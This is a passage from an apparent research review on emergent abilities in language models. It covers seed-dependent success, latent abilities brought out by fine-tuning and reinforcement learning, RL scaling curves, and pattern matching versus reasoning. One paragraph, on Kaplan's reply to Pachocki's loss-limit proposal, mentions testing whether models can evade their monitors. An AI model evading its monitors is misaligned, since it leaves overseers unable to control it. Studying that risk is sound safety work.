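Strict scoring alone does not explain the two clusters. For addition, Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, and the scores still formed clusters. This measure emphasises failure, since one bad token determines it, but they chose it because errors were rare enough to disappear in an average. On the counting task, the failures were more spread out under the continuous measure.

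Success at addition did become possible abruptly. No model with fewer than three layers succeeded, whatever its seed, but a cluster of good scores appeared among three-layer models. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so typical models can start to succeed at a size well above that minimum.

Chance can also make larger models look worse. On the counting task, the average score fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The successful runs improved throughout, but a smaller share of runs succeeded at intermediate widths, which lowered the average. Some of the U-shaped curves from the Inverse Scaling Prize may have a similar cause, though nobody has trained the large models enough times to check.

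### MMLU and English grammar

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this with 80 random seeds for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to 0%. At 10%, the models split into one cluster scoring near 0% and another scoring 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. The split also appeared in the loss, where a statistical test showed that a single cluster was very unlikely (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss had only one cluster, so it didn't show which models had succeeded.

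Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a model near 0% was failing to give valid answers. The clusters mainly separate models that had relearned the multiple-choice format from those that had not, and are weaker evidence of differences in knowledge or reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 10% MMLU questions, every run scored around 25% or higher. They attribute this to the model's size, but the larger model also went through its training data five times, while the smaller one did so only twice.

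In one grammar experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, the correct one and one that simply moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The test used sentences for which the rules give different results, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the wrong rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most three-layer models scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models were more consistent, even when they had learned the wrong rule.

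### What changes at the moment of success

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment in training when an ability appears. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and 154 checkpoints per run (saved copies from different points in training). The tasks included repeating a string of numbers, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

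In the string task, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, but the timing at each size varied widely between seeds. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 updates (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the jump happened within less than 1% of the run.

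Baherwani and colleagues then took the first checkpoint that solved a task and copied some of its attention patterns into the checkpoint before it. An attention pattern determines which earlier tokens a head draws on. Copying the patterns of the 16 heads with the most effect closed most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints. In the string task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and the model needed both. So the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the remaining processing, but its heads drew on the wrong tokens.

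The researchers chose the 16 heads by how much each helped on the same prompt, so the test favoured those heads. They also defined most tasks by a single example, because the same model learned different examples of a task at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, two examples of the string task shared on average 6 of their 26 important heads. That is several times more than expected by chance, but most of the heads differed, which suggests that a score over many examples would rise less abruptly than the probability on one.

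Further experiments on artificial data suggest why attention patterns take so long to learn. In one task, each cell in a row depends on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, a small transformer made no progress in 10,000 updates. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right cells, it learned the task almost immediately. Networks with more attention heads also learned faster. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head gives the model a separate chance of finding a useful pattern, so larger models have more chances.

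### Why small models miss rare skills

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ask whether a small model could catch up with a larger one by training for longer. In the Chinchilla formula, unlimited text removes the penalty for limited data but not the penalty for small size. With the original constants, a model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters could never reach Chinchilla's loss, however much of the same kind of text it trained on. With the refitted constants, the limit is about 12 billion. This argument extends the formula far beyond the measured range, and Huang and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

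Researchers added two made-up tasks to ordinary training text and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to learn a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens from examples showing which of two tokens came first. Different versions of the training data had between about 1,000 examples per batch (the text used for one update) and one example every ten batches. Larger models learned tasks that appeared much less often than those smaller models could learn, and they also answered correctly on pairs absent from the training data.

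Small models mostly failed because they lost what they had learned. An example of a rare task shifts the parameters slightly in a useful direction, but in a small network the updates for common tasks change the same parameters and undo the shift before the next example arrives. A larger network soon handles the common tasks well, so they cause smaller updates that don't undo its progress on the rare task. Models did worse when the same number of examples came in widely spaced bunches instead of being spread evenly, as this explanation predicts.

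This gives step 3 of the argument for near-term AGI a plausible mechanism, since a larger model should keep acquiring skills that are too rare for a smaller one to learn. It also means that no ability requires a fixed model size. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of a skill to the data may be cheaper than enlarging the model, which fits the earlier case of a PaLM model that succeeded where larger GPT-3 models failed. But the mechanism gives no reason to expect pretraining to produce an ability that would hardly ever help predict the training text.

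### What this changes in the dispute over emergence

Wei and colleagues were right that some models have an ability that others lack, and that a more lenient score does not always remove the difference. But a curve with one training run per model size cannot show the smallest size at which a model can learn the ability. With a luckier random seed or more suitable training data, a much smaller model may learn an ability that seems to require a very large one.

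The Stanford "mirage" paper was right that something gradual often lies behind a jump. In these experiments, the gradual quantity is the probability that a training run succeeds, which can't be measured on a single model by changing the metric. A forecaster would need many runs at each size, and even a perfect forecast would only give the share of models that size that will have the ability, such as 70%. The random seed matters most for abilities that models of a given size can only just learn. Well above that size, nearly every run succeeds.

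Other evidence suggests that chance plays a smaller part in ordinary pretraining. In the token experiments by Wang and colleagues, runs with different seeds learned the same token at about the same time. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average task scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds at 3 billion parameters. Both results are compatible with the two clusters. An average over many tasks can stay stable while single tasks succeed in one run and fail in another, and three seeds are too few to reveal clusters. Wang and colleagues tested text of the same kind as the training data, whereas the addition and counting models had to generalize beyond their training data.

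### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in the experiments on attention patterns has 410 million parameters, and Chinchilla, from 2022, is 170 times as large. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Research on induction heads gives a reason for caution about extrapolating from small models. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples, and their very different roles became clear only in larger models.

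The general mechanism is more likely to carry over to frontier models than any particular threshold is. Frontier models also start from random weights and learn from text in which some skills are much rarer than others. But their developers cannot repeat a full training run hundreds of times, so no one has directly measured how much these models' abilities depend on chance.

Chance may also affect what a model learns in later training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied reinforcement learning in a small artificial environment where an agent could discover a new kind of action. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that would include a success with that action. When this number was low, training only strengthened what the agent already tended to do, and when it was high, the agent learned the action and applied it widely. Near the threshold,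 the result depended on luck, so a single run could be misleading whether it succeeded or failed.

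## New abilities or better use of old ones

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because it has the ability but the test doesn't bring it out. Many critics of emergence suspect the latter. They think pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities, and that prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only make them usable. Researchers have tested this by removing these aids, adding more of them, and giving models hundreds of attempts at the same problem.

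### Taking away the prompt

Most of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed in 2022 came from tests in which the model saw a few solved examples before each question. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2023) asked which abilities would remain without those examples. They argued that leaving out the examples is not enough, because developers had trained many models to follow instructions, and for these models an instruction may serve the same purpose as a set of examples. A clean test therefore has to give questions without examples to a model that has not been trained to follow instructions.

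The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, using 18 models with 60 million to 175 billion parameters. Under the clean conditions, most of the reported jumps disappeared. Improvements remained on tasks such as judging the grammar of invented words, which they put down to knowledge of language, and answering questions about Hindu mythology, which they put down to memory. They concluded that emergent abilities are a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge, and found no evidence that reasoning emerges.

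The experiments support a narrower conclusion. A base model continues text, so it may follow a bare question with three more questions, as an exam paper would. Such a failure is weak evidence about whether it could have worked out the answer. In-context learning doesn't explain away the ability either. All the GPT-3 models were prompted with the same kind of worked sums, yet only the largest could reliably add three-digit numbers. A handful of sums does not contain a method for adding, so the largest model must already have had something the smaller ones lacked.

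Lu and colleagues showed that the models displayed these abilities only when the user cued them. This finding is more relevant to the fear that models will acquire hidden skills and use them on their own initiative than to the argument for near-term AGI, which requires models that can do the work when asked.

### Adding a little training

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, went the other way and gave weak models extra help. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. They applied it to saved copies of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and described each task with a line that is flat down to some loss and then rises:

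score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, and B is the score from guessing. E, the "point of emergence", is the loss at which the score starts to improve, and A is the slope of the rise from there.

Fine-tuning let weaker models do better than guessing by raising E, the loss below which scores start to improve. In an invented example, guessing scores 25%, every 0.1 of loss below E adds ten points, and E is 1.8 when the model only sees a few examples in its prompt. A model with a loss of 1.9 then scores 25%. If fine-tuning raises E to 2.0, the same model scores 35%. Fine-tuning on more examples raised E further, and models of different sizes with the same loss benefited by the same amount.

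This makes a forecast possible. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the copies of the smallest model on varying amounts of data, D, and fitted a curve to how E moved:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are fitted constants. Reducing D to the handful of examples in a prompt gives the predicted point of emergence without fine-tuning. The researchers tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. The smallest model was at or near chance on all four, apart from a few late checkpoints that had just begun to improve on GSM8K. The larger models had clearly improved, so the researchers could check their predictions, and all four were within 0.1 of the true loss. They could forecast emergence using models trained with about a quarter to a half of the necessary compute.

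That is a short lead, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge, compared with OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4's programming performance. The margin of 0.1 is also generous. By the original Chinchilla constants, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need about six times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. Several predictions were well within the margin, though.

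Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning the models, the researchers also predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large.

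The shift suggests, but does not prove, that the ability was there all along. A few hundred examples were often enough to move E, and a few hundred school maths problems could hardly teach arithmetic to a network that had learned none. But larger amounts of data moved E further, as one would expect if fine-tuning were teaching the task. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have produced anyway. Either way, a model's score with an ordinary prompt can understate how close the model is to having an ability.

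### Many attempts at the same problem

The dispute is sharpest over reinforcement learning, because developers now rely on it for much of their progress in mathematics and programming. GRPO, a common algorithm, takes several solutions to the same problem, marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and gives it an advantage:

advantage = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

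If one solution in eight is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right solution gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so training makes the right solution more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has only a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries.

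Training of this kind strengthens what the model already does now and then. Whether it can do more is harder to say, and the standard test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Researchers estimate it by sampling n solutions, counting the c correct ones, and working out how often a random selection of k would include one:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k wrong solutions) / (ways to choose any k solutions)

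If two of ten samples are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct sample, so pass@5 is 78%.

An invented example shows how a base model can score lower than its reinforcement-trained version at small k but higher at large k. The base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B.

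| Attempts (k) | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

The trained model does far better than the base model with one attempt per problem, but with a hundred attempts the base model solves nearly every problem while the trained model still solves only half.

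Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, mostly with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts.

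In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's single-attempt score on new problems nearly tripled, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell by five points, mostly after training step 150. From then on, the model gained 16 points on its training problems and only three on new ones, so part of the decline may come from training too long on a small set of problems.

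The evidence that reinforcement learning adds little at large k is stronger than the evidence that it reduces what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and on MATH500, an easier set of problems, all six scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). However, this test leaves little room to detect a new ability because the base model already solves nearly every problem.

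The overlap between the problems each model could solve is stronger evidence. Given enough attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

Lucky guesses could distort such a comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the questions that were easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had answered seven of these correctly, and for five of the six they could judge, at least one solution was sound. The sample is small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a program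 is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

A distilled model, meaning one trained on a stronger model's written solutions, did beat its base model at every k, so pass@k can show when training extends what a model can do. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it might have written them itself, though they checked this on only two problems.

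Their explanation was that a language model has far too many possible outputs to explore at random. A program that learns Go can try unfamiliar moves and sometimes win, but a language model that strays far from the outputs pretraining made likely will usually produce nonsense and get no reward. They expected longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of feedback to help overcome this limit.

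### Problems the base model never solved

Longer training does seem to help on some tasks. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles, and took measures to keep its outputs varied. The trained model solved some of the puzzles that the starting model failed to solve however many attempts it had. When the models were allowed many attempts, the gains were greatest where the starting model was weak. On mathematics, where it was already strong, they were small or even negative, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had itself learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so it was not strictly a base model.

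A cleaner test uses problems that the model is unlikely to have met. For *DELTA-Code*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) generated families of programming problems and picked some that the starting model never solved in many attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. They then tried giving partial credit for programs that passed some of their tests, and later rewarded only programs that passed all of them. The model solved almost nothing for a long time, then improved steeply to nearly perfect scores. The new skill carried over to harder problems of the same family and to combinations of familiar skills, but poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training on problems in a helpful order can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of the base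 model.

These results can be reconciled with those of Yue and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. A five-step problem of the same kind is within reach, because the model succeeds on 3% of attempts and has a 22% chance of at least one success in eight. If training on short problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve 36% of the long ones. This would count as a new ability under the pass@k test, even though the base model could already do every step.

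The calculation is idealised, but it shows that the component skills can be latent in a model even when the combined ability is not. It also suggests why the two sides' experiments disagree. Yue and colleagues trained on problems that the base model could often solve if it tried repeatedly, which left few problems for it to learn to solve for the first time. Sun and colleagues chose problems the base model could not solve at all and designed training that led up to them.

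### Returns on more training and longer thinking

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curve, with a different shape from the one for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on training runs and found that scores on held-out problems follow an S-shaped curve:

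score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before it and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose that R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and M is 10,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% |

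In this invented case, the second and third rows each add 16 points, and the last tenfold increase adds three. A score on a fixed set of problems levels off sooner than pretraining loss. The loss also has a floor, but it follows a power law that approaches the floor so slowly that a developer can keep making small improvements for a long time.

Khatri and colleagues predicted the later part of a 100,000-GPU-hour training run from the earlier part. Many details of the training method changed only how quickly the model's score approached its ceiling. Other details changed the ceiling itself, as did using a larger model or letting it write longer solutions. The base model therefore isn't the only thing that sets the ceiling, and a score that levels off may reflect the training method or the choice of problems. A method with a low ceiling can also look better at first, so small experiments can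 be misleading here too.

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to write out longer chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more compute each time someone uses the model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord separated the gains from more training from the gains from longer reasoning, using the charts OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. By his reading, the score on AIME problems rose from about 33% to 66% with a hundred times as much training compute, and from about 20% to 80% with a hundred times as much thinking. A tenfold increase therefore added about 16 points in training and 30 in thinking, so a developer would need roughly a hundred times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from ten times as much thinking.

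Ord reached a similar result by comparing Claude models with and without reasoning training at different output lengths. On the maths and science tests he examined, most of the improvement came with longer reasoning, though a smaller part appeared even in short answers. He takes this as bad news for the economics of AI, because a company pays for training once but for reasoning on every task.

A model without this training would gain much less from longer reasoning, because it wouldn't have learned to check its work or drop a bad approach. Some of what Ord counts as the effect of thinking is therefore an effect of training that appears only when the model can reason at length. His cost argument still holds, at least until developers find ways to get the same result from shorter reasoning.

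### The same loss and a higher score

Kaplan extended this dispute to loss curves when he published Anthropic's in December 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses losses from OpenAI's chart and capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
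|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by at most 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

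Shared or similar pretraining probably explains the equal losses. The forecasting group AI Futures Project guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that OpenAI made its reasoning models by training existing base models further. If o1 and o3 started from GPT-4o's base model, or a very similar one, their pretraining loss must be nearly the same as GPT-4o's. Comparing them with GPT-4o would then be close to a before-and-after test of everything that follows pretraining.

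*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The 22 points don't isolate its effect, because they also include the effects of longer thinking and of any fine-tuning on high-quality examples, which AI Futures Project thinks OpenAI also used. The timing fits a large role for reinforcement learning, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a faster rise in its index to April 2024, roughly when the leading companies turned to reasoning models.

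According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a low loss usually guarantees a minimum level of capability but not a maximum, since later training can take a model well above that minimum. He was replying to Pachocki, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

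It would also change what developers do. They could pretrain smaller models and use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. Lorica notes that they could also use the wait to find better training methods. Kaplan would rather score models' capabilities after all training, test whether they can evade their monitors, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

All these numbers are compatible with Pachocki's view that most methods only harness the intelligence pretraining produces. On this view, o3's abilities were already in GPT-4o's base model, and later training brought them out. But then the loss measures how good the base model is and not how much of its ability anyone can use, and the latter accounted for 22 points in this case.

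### What "already latent" implies

In a weak sense, every ability is latent in every language model. A model gives some probability to any sequence of tokens, so with enough attempts it would produce a correct proof of anything provable. Yue and colleagues recognise this, and defend their test by arguing that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible. A claim that a model already had an ability is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the number of attempts.

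The value of those attempts depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. A program that passes its tests is useful even if 49 others failed first, so a base model with a 2% success rate can do a good programmer's work, though slowly and expensively. Legal opinions and medical diagnoses have no such check, so one sound answer among 50 doesn't help a client. In those fields, training that raises the success rate from 2% to 90% gives users something they could not get from the base model, however many attempts they paid for. Such an ability is real even if training only made it reliable, and an argument for near-term AGI can count it.

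For the same reason, the pessimistic reading of reinforcement learning leaves more room for progress than it might seem to. In the experiment with 821 new problems, the trained model solved 28% on the first attempt, and its base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. Even if the base model is the limit, better training could more than double the trained model's first-attempt score. Gains beyond that would have to come from better pretraining, stronger teachers, or curricula like the one that worked for Sun and colleagues.

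Latent abilities do make forecasting harder for people who watch only the loss or only scores from ordinary prompts. Nobody could have predicted o3's score from GPT-4o's loss. But latent abilities can make forecasting easier for people willing to experiment, because they can use fine-tuning, hints or repeated attempts to find an ability in today's models before it appears in ordinary use. The hardest abilities to foresee require many steps that a model can do individually but won't combine successfully in any practical number of attempts.

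## Evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning

A model can get the right answer without having a method that would work on a slightly different problem. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which combine words based on how often they occur together, without regard to meaning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks do badly on cases unlike their training examples. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, takes a milder view. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

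If these critics are right, high scores are weak evidence of general competence, and step 4 of the argument for near-term AGI fails. Testing their view requires problems that a pattern-matcher and a reasoner would answer differently. Most researchers create these by changing familiar problems.

### Four ways to reach a right answer

"Pattern-matching" can mean several things. A model may recall an answer from its training text. It may recognise the type of problem and put the new numbers into a familiar solution, as if filling in a form. Or it may have learned many small steps that it strings together without a reliable plan for the whole. A general procedure works on every problem of its kind, however unlike the training text. The same change to a problem should therefore have different effects:

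| How the model gets its answer | New wording, same problem | New numbers | More steps | Unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls it | May fail | Gives the old answer | Fails | Gives the old answer |
| Fills in a template | Succeeds if it still recognises the type | Succeeds | Fails if it knows no template that long | Applies the usual rules |
| Chains learned steps | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails more often as steps are added | Fails on steps it never learned |
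| Follows a general procedure | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds, apart from slips | Succeeds once it understands the rules |

The predictions for recall follow *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), which uses them to tell memory from reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval that survives only small changes in wording, and notes that many MMLU questions require only a remembered fact or definition.

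Longer problems are the least informative test of whether a model reasons. Errors compound over many steps even for someone who knows the right procedure, so a lower score on longer problems does not by itself show that the model lacks the procedure. A model may also recall one answer and work out the next. Changes to a problem that confuse models may confuse people too.

### Test questions in the training data

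Contamination means a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when developers train on much of the internet, and it can make recall look like reasoning. On a multilingual version of the school maths test GSM8K, some reasoning models still gave the right answer after researchers removed all of their written reasoning. The models may have worked out the answer internally or remembered it.

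*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, reports that models did worse on the 2025 AIME maths competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better. This suggests that some of the 2024 questions had leaked into the training data.

A more controlled method is to make new versions of old questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests that required the same reasoning as the original. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9B, for example, scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79% on the new versions.

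The drop in scores is weak evidence that the models had memorised some of the original questions. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points, and the new versions had somewhat more three-digit answers. Other researchers used a different statistical test and found no significant drop, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this result follows if one accepts the test's assumptions.

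The large variation in scores among the 50 tests, which they also took as evidence of pattern matching, needs no special explanation. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, while a solver with a fixed 79% chance of getting each question right would have one of about 4.1 points.

The experiment rules out pure recall, since a model that only remembered answers would have failed nearly all the new versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95% on both the original and new versions.

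*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tests whether models recall answers by making problems unsolvable. It uses 53 puzzles from a British linguistics competition, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences. After the researchers removed some of the sentences, three frontier models still gave some answers that nobody could have derived from the rest. The models may have recalled the published solutions or guessed from better-known languages, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

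### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has.

- Friday: 44
- Saturday: 58
- Sunday: 2 × 44 = 88
- Total: 44 + 58 + 88 = 190

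"GSM-Symbolic" (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) includes a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five from Sunday's 88 and answered 185, though they did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They seem to have been filling in a template, since "but five of them" in a school maths problem usually introduces something to take away, such as rotten fruit.

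The researchers made such changes throughout the test. They also made harder versions by adding clauses that do matter:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

The drops in the last column are much too large to be due to chance. Most models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. But the stronger models' scores fell much less, and the reasoning model o1-preview did about as well with two more relevant clauses as without them.

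Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test the altered problems on people, who might make similar mistakes, since pupils learn that nearly every number in a maths problem matters. Some of the problems are also less clear than the one about kiwis. In one, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39, but the wording makes this an easy mistake.

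### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, simply because Monday is three days after Friday.

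Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and every model's score dropped. The 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick.

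The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that the models relied on memory, because remembering the original riddle should not make the altered version harder for a model that works out each answer from the question.

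The human results are less impressive than they look because people tended to take every question literally, which works on the altered riddles but fails on many real ones. Across both kinds, people scored 65.8% and the models averaged 67.9%. The models tended to look for a trick, which suits real riddles, but they adapted somewhat, looking for one in 83% of real riddles and 50% of altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted most of the time and got 91% right overall.

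All the models answered without extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The study therefore shows that strong models from early 2026 still relied on familiar templates when they answered quickly. It did not test whether they would have caught the mistake with time to check.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks on which models did well and made "counterfactual" versions with different rules that require the same kind of reasoning. Models had to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, run programs in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and add numbers in bases other than ten.

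In base 9, the digits go up to 8 and "10" means nine. To find 46 + 35, we first add 6 and 5 to get eleven, which is one nine plus two, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82. A model that adds in base 10 instead will answer 81.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did worse on the changed tasks than on the originals, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The researchers also checked whether the models understood the rules by asking simple questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did much worse on the changed tasks.

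Unfamiliar tasks may also be harder. For example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. But difficulty alone does not easily explain why all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Every version of the pattern-matching account predicts this result, because programmers use bases 8 and 16, which makes them more common in training text.

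Wu and colleagues argue that reasoning and reciting can coexist in models. Most scores on the changed tasks were above chance, and models that were better at the ordinary version tended to be better at the changed one. The researchers expect that people would adapt to the new rules given enough time, but they did not test this.

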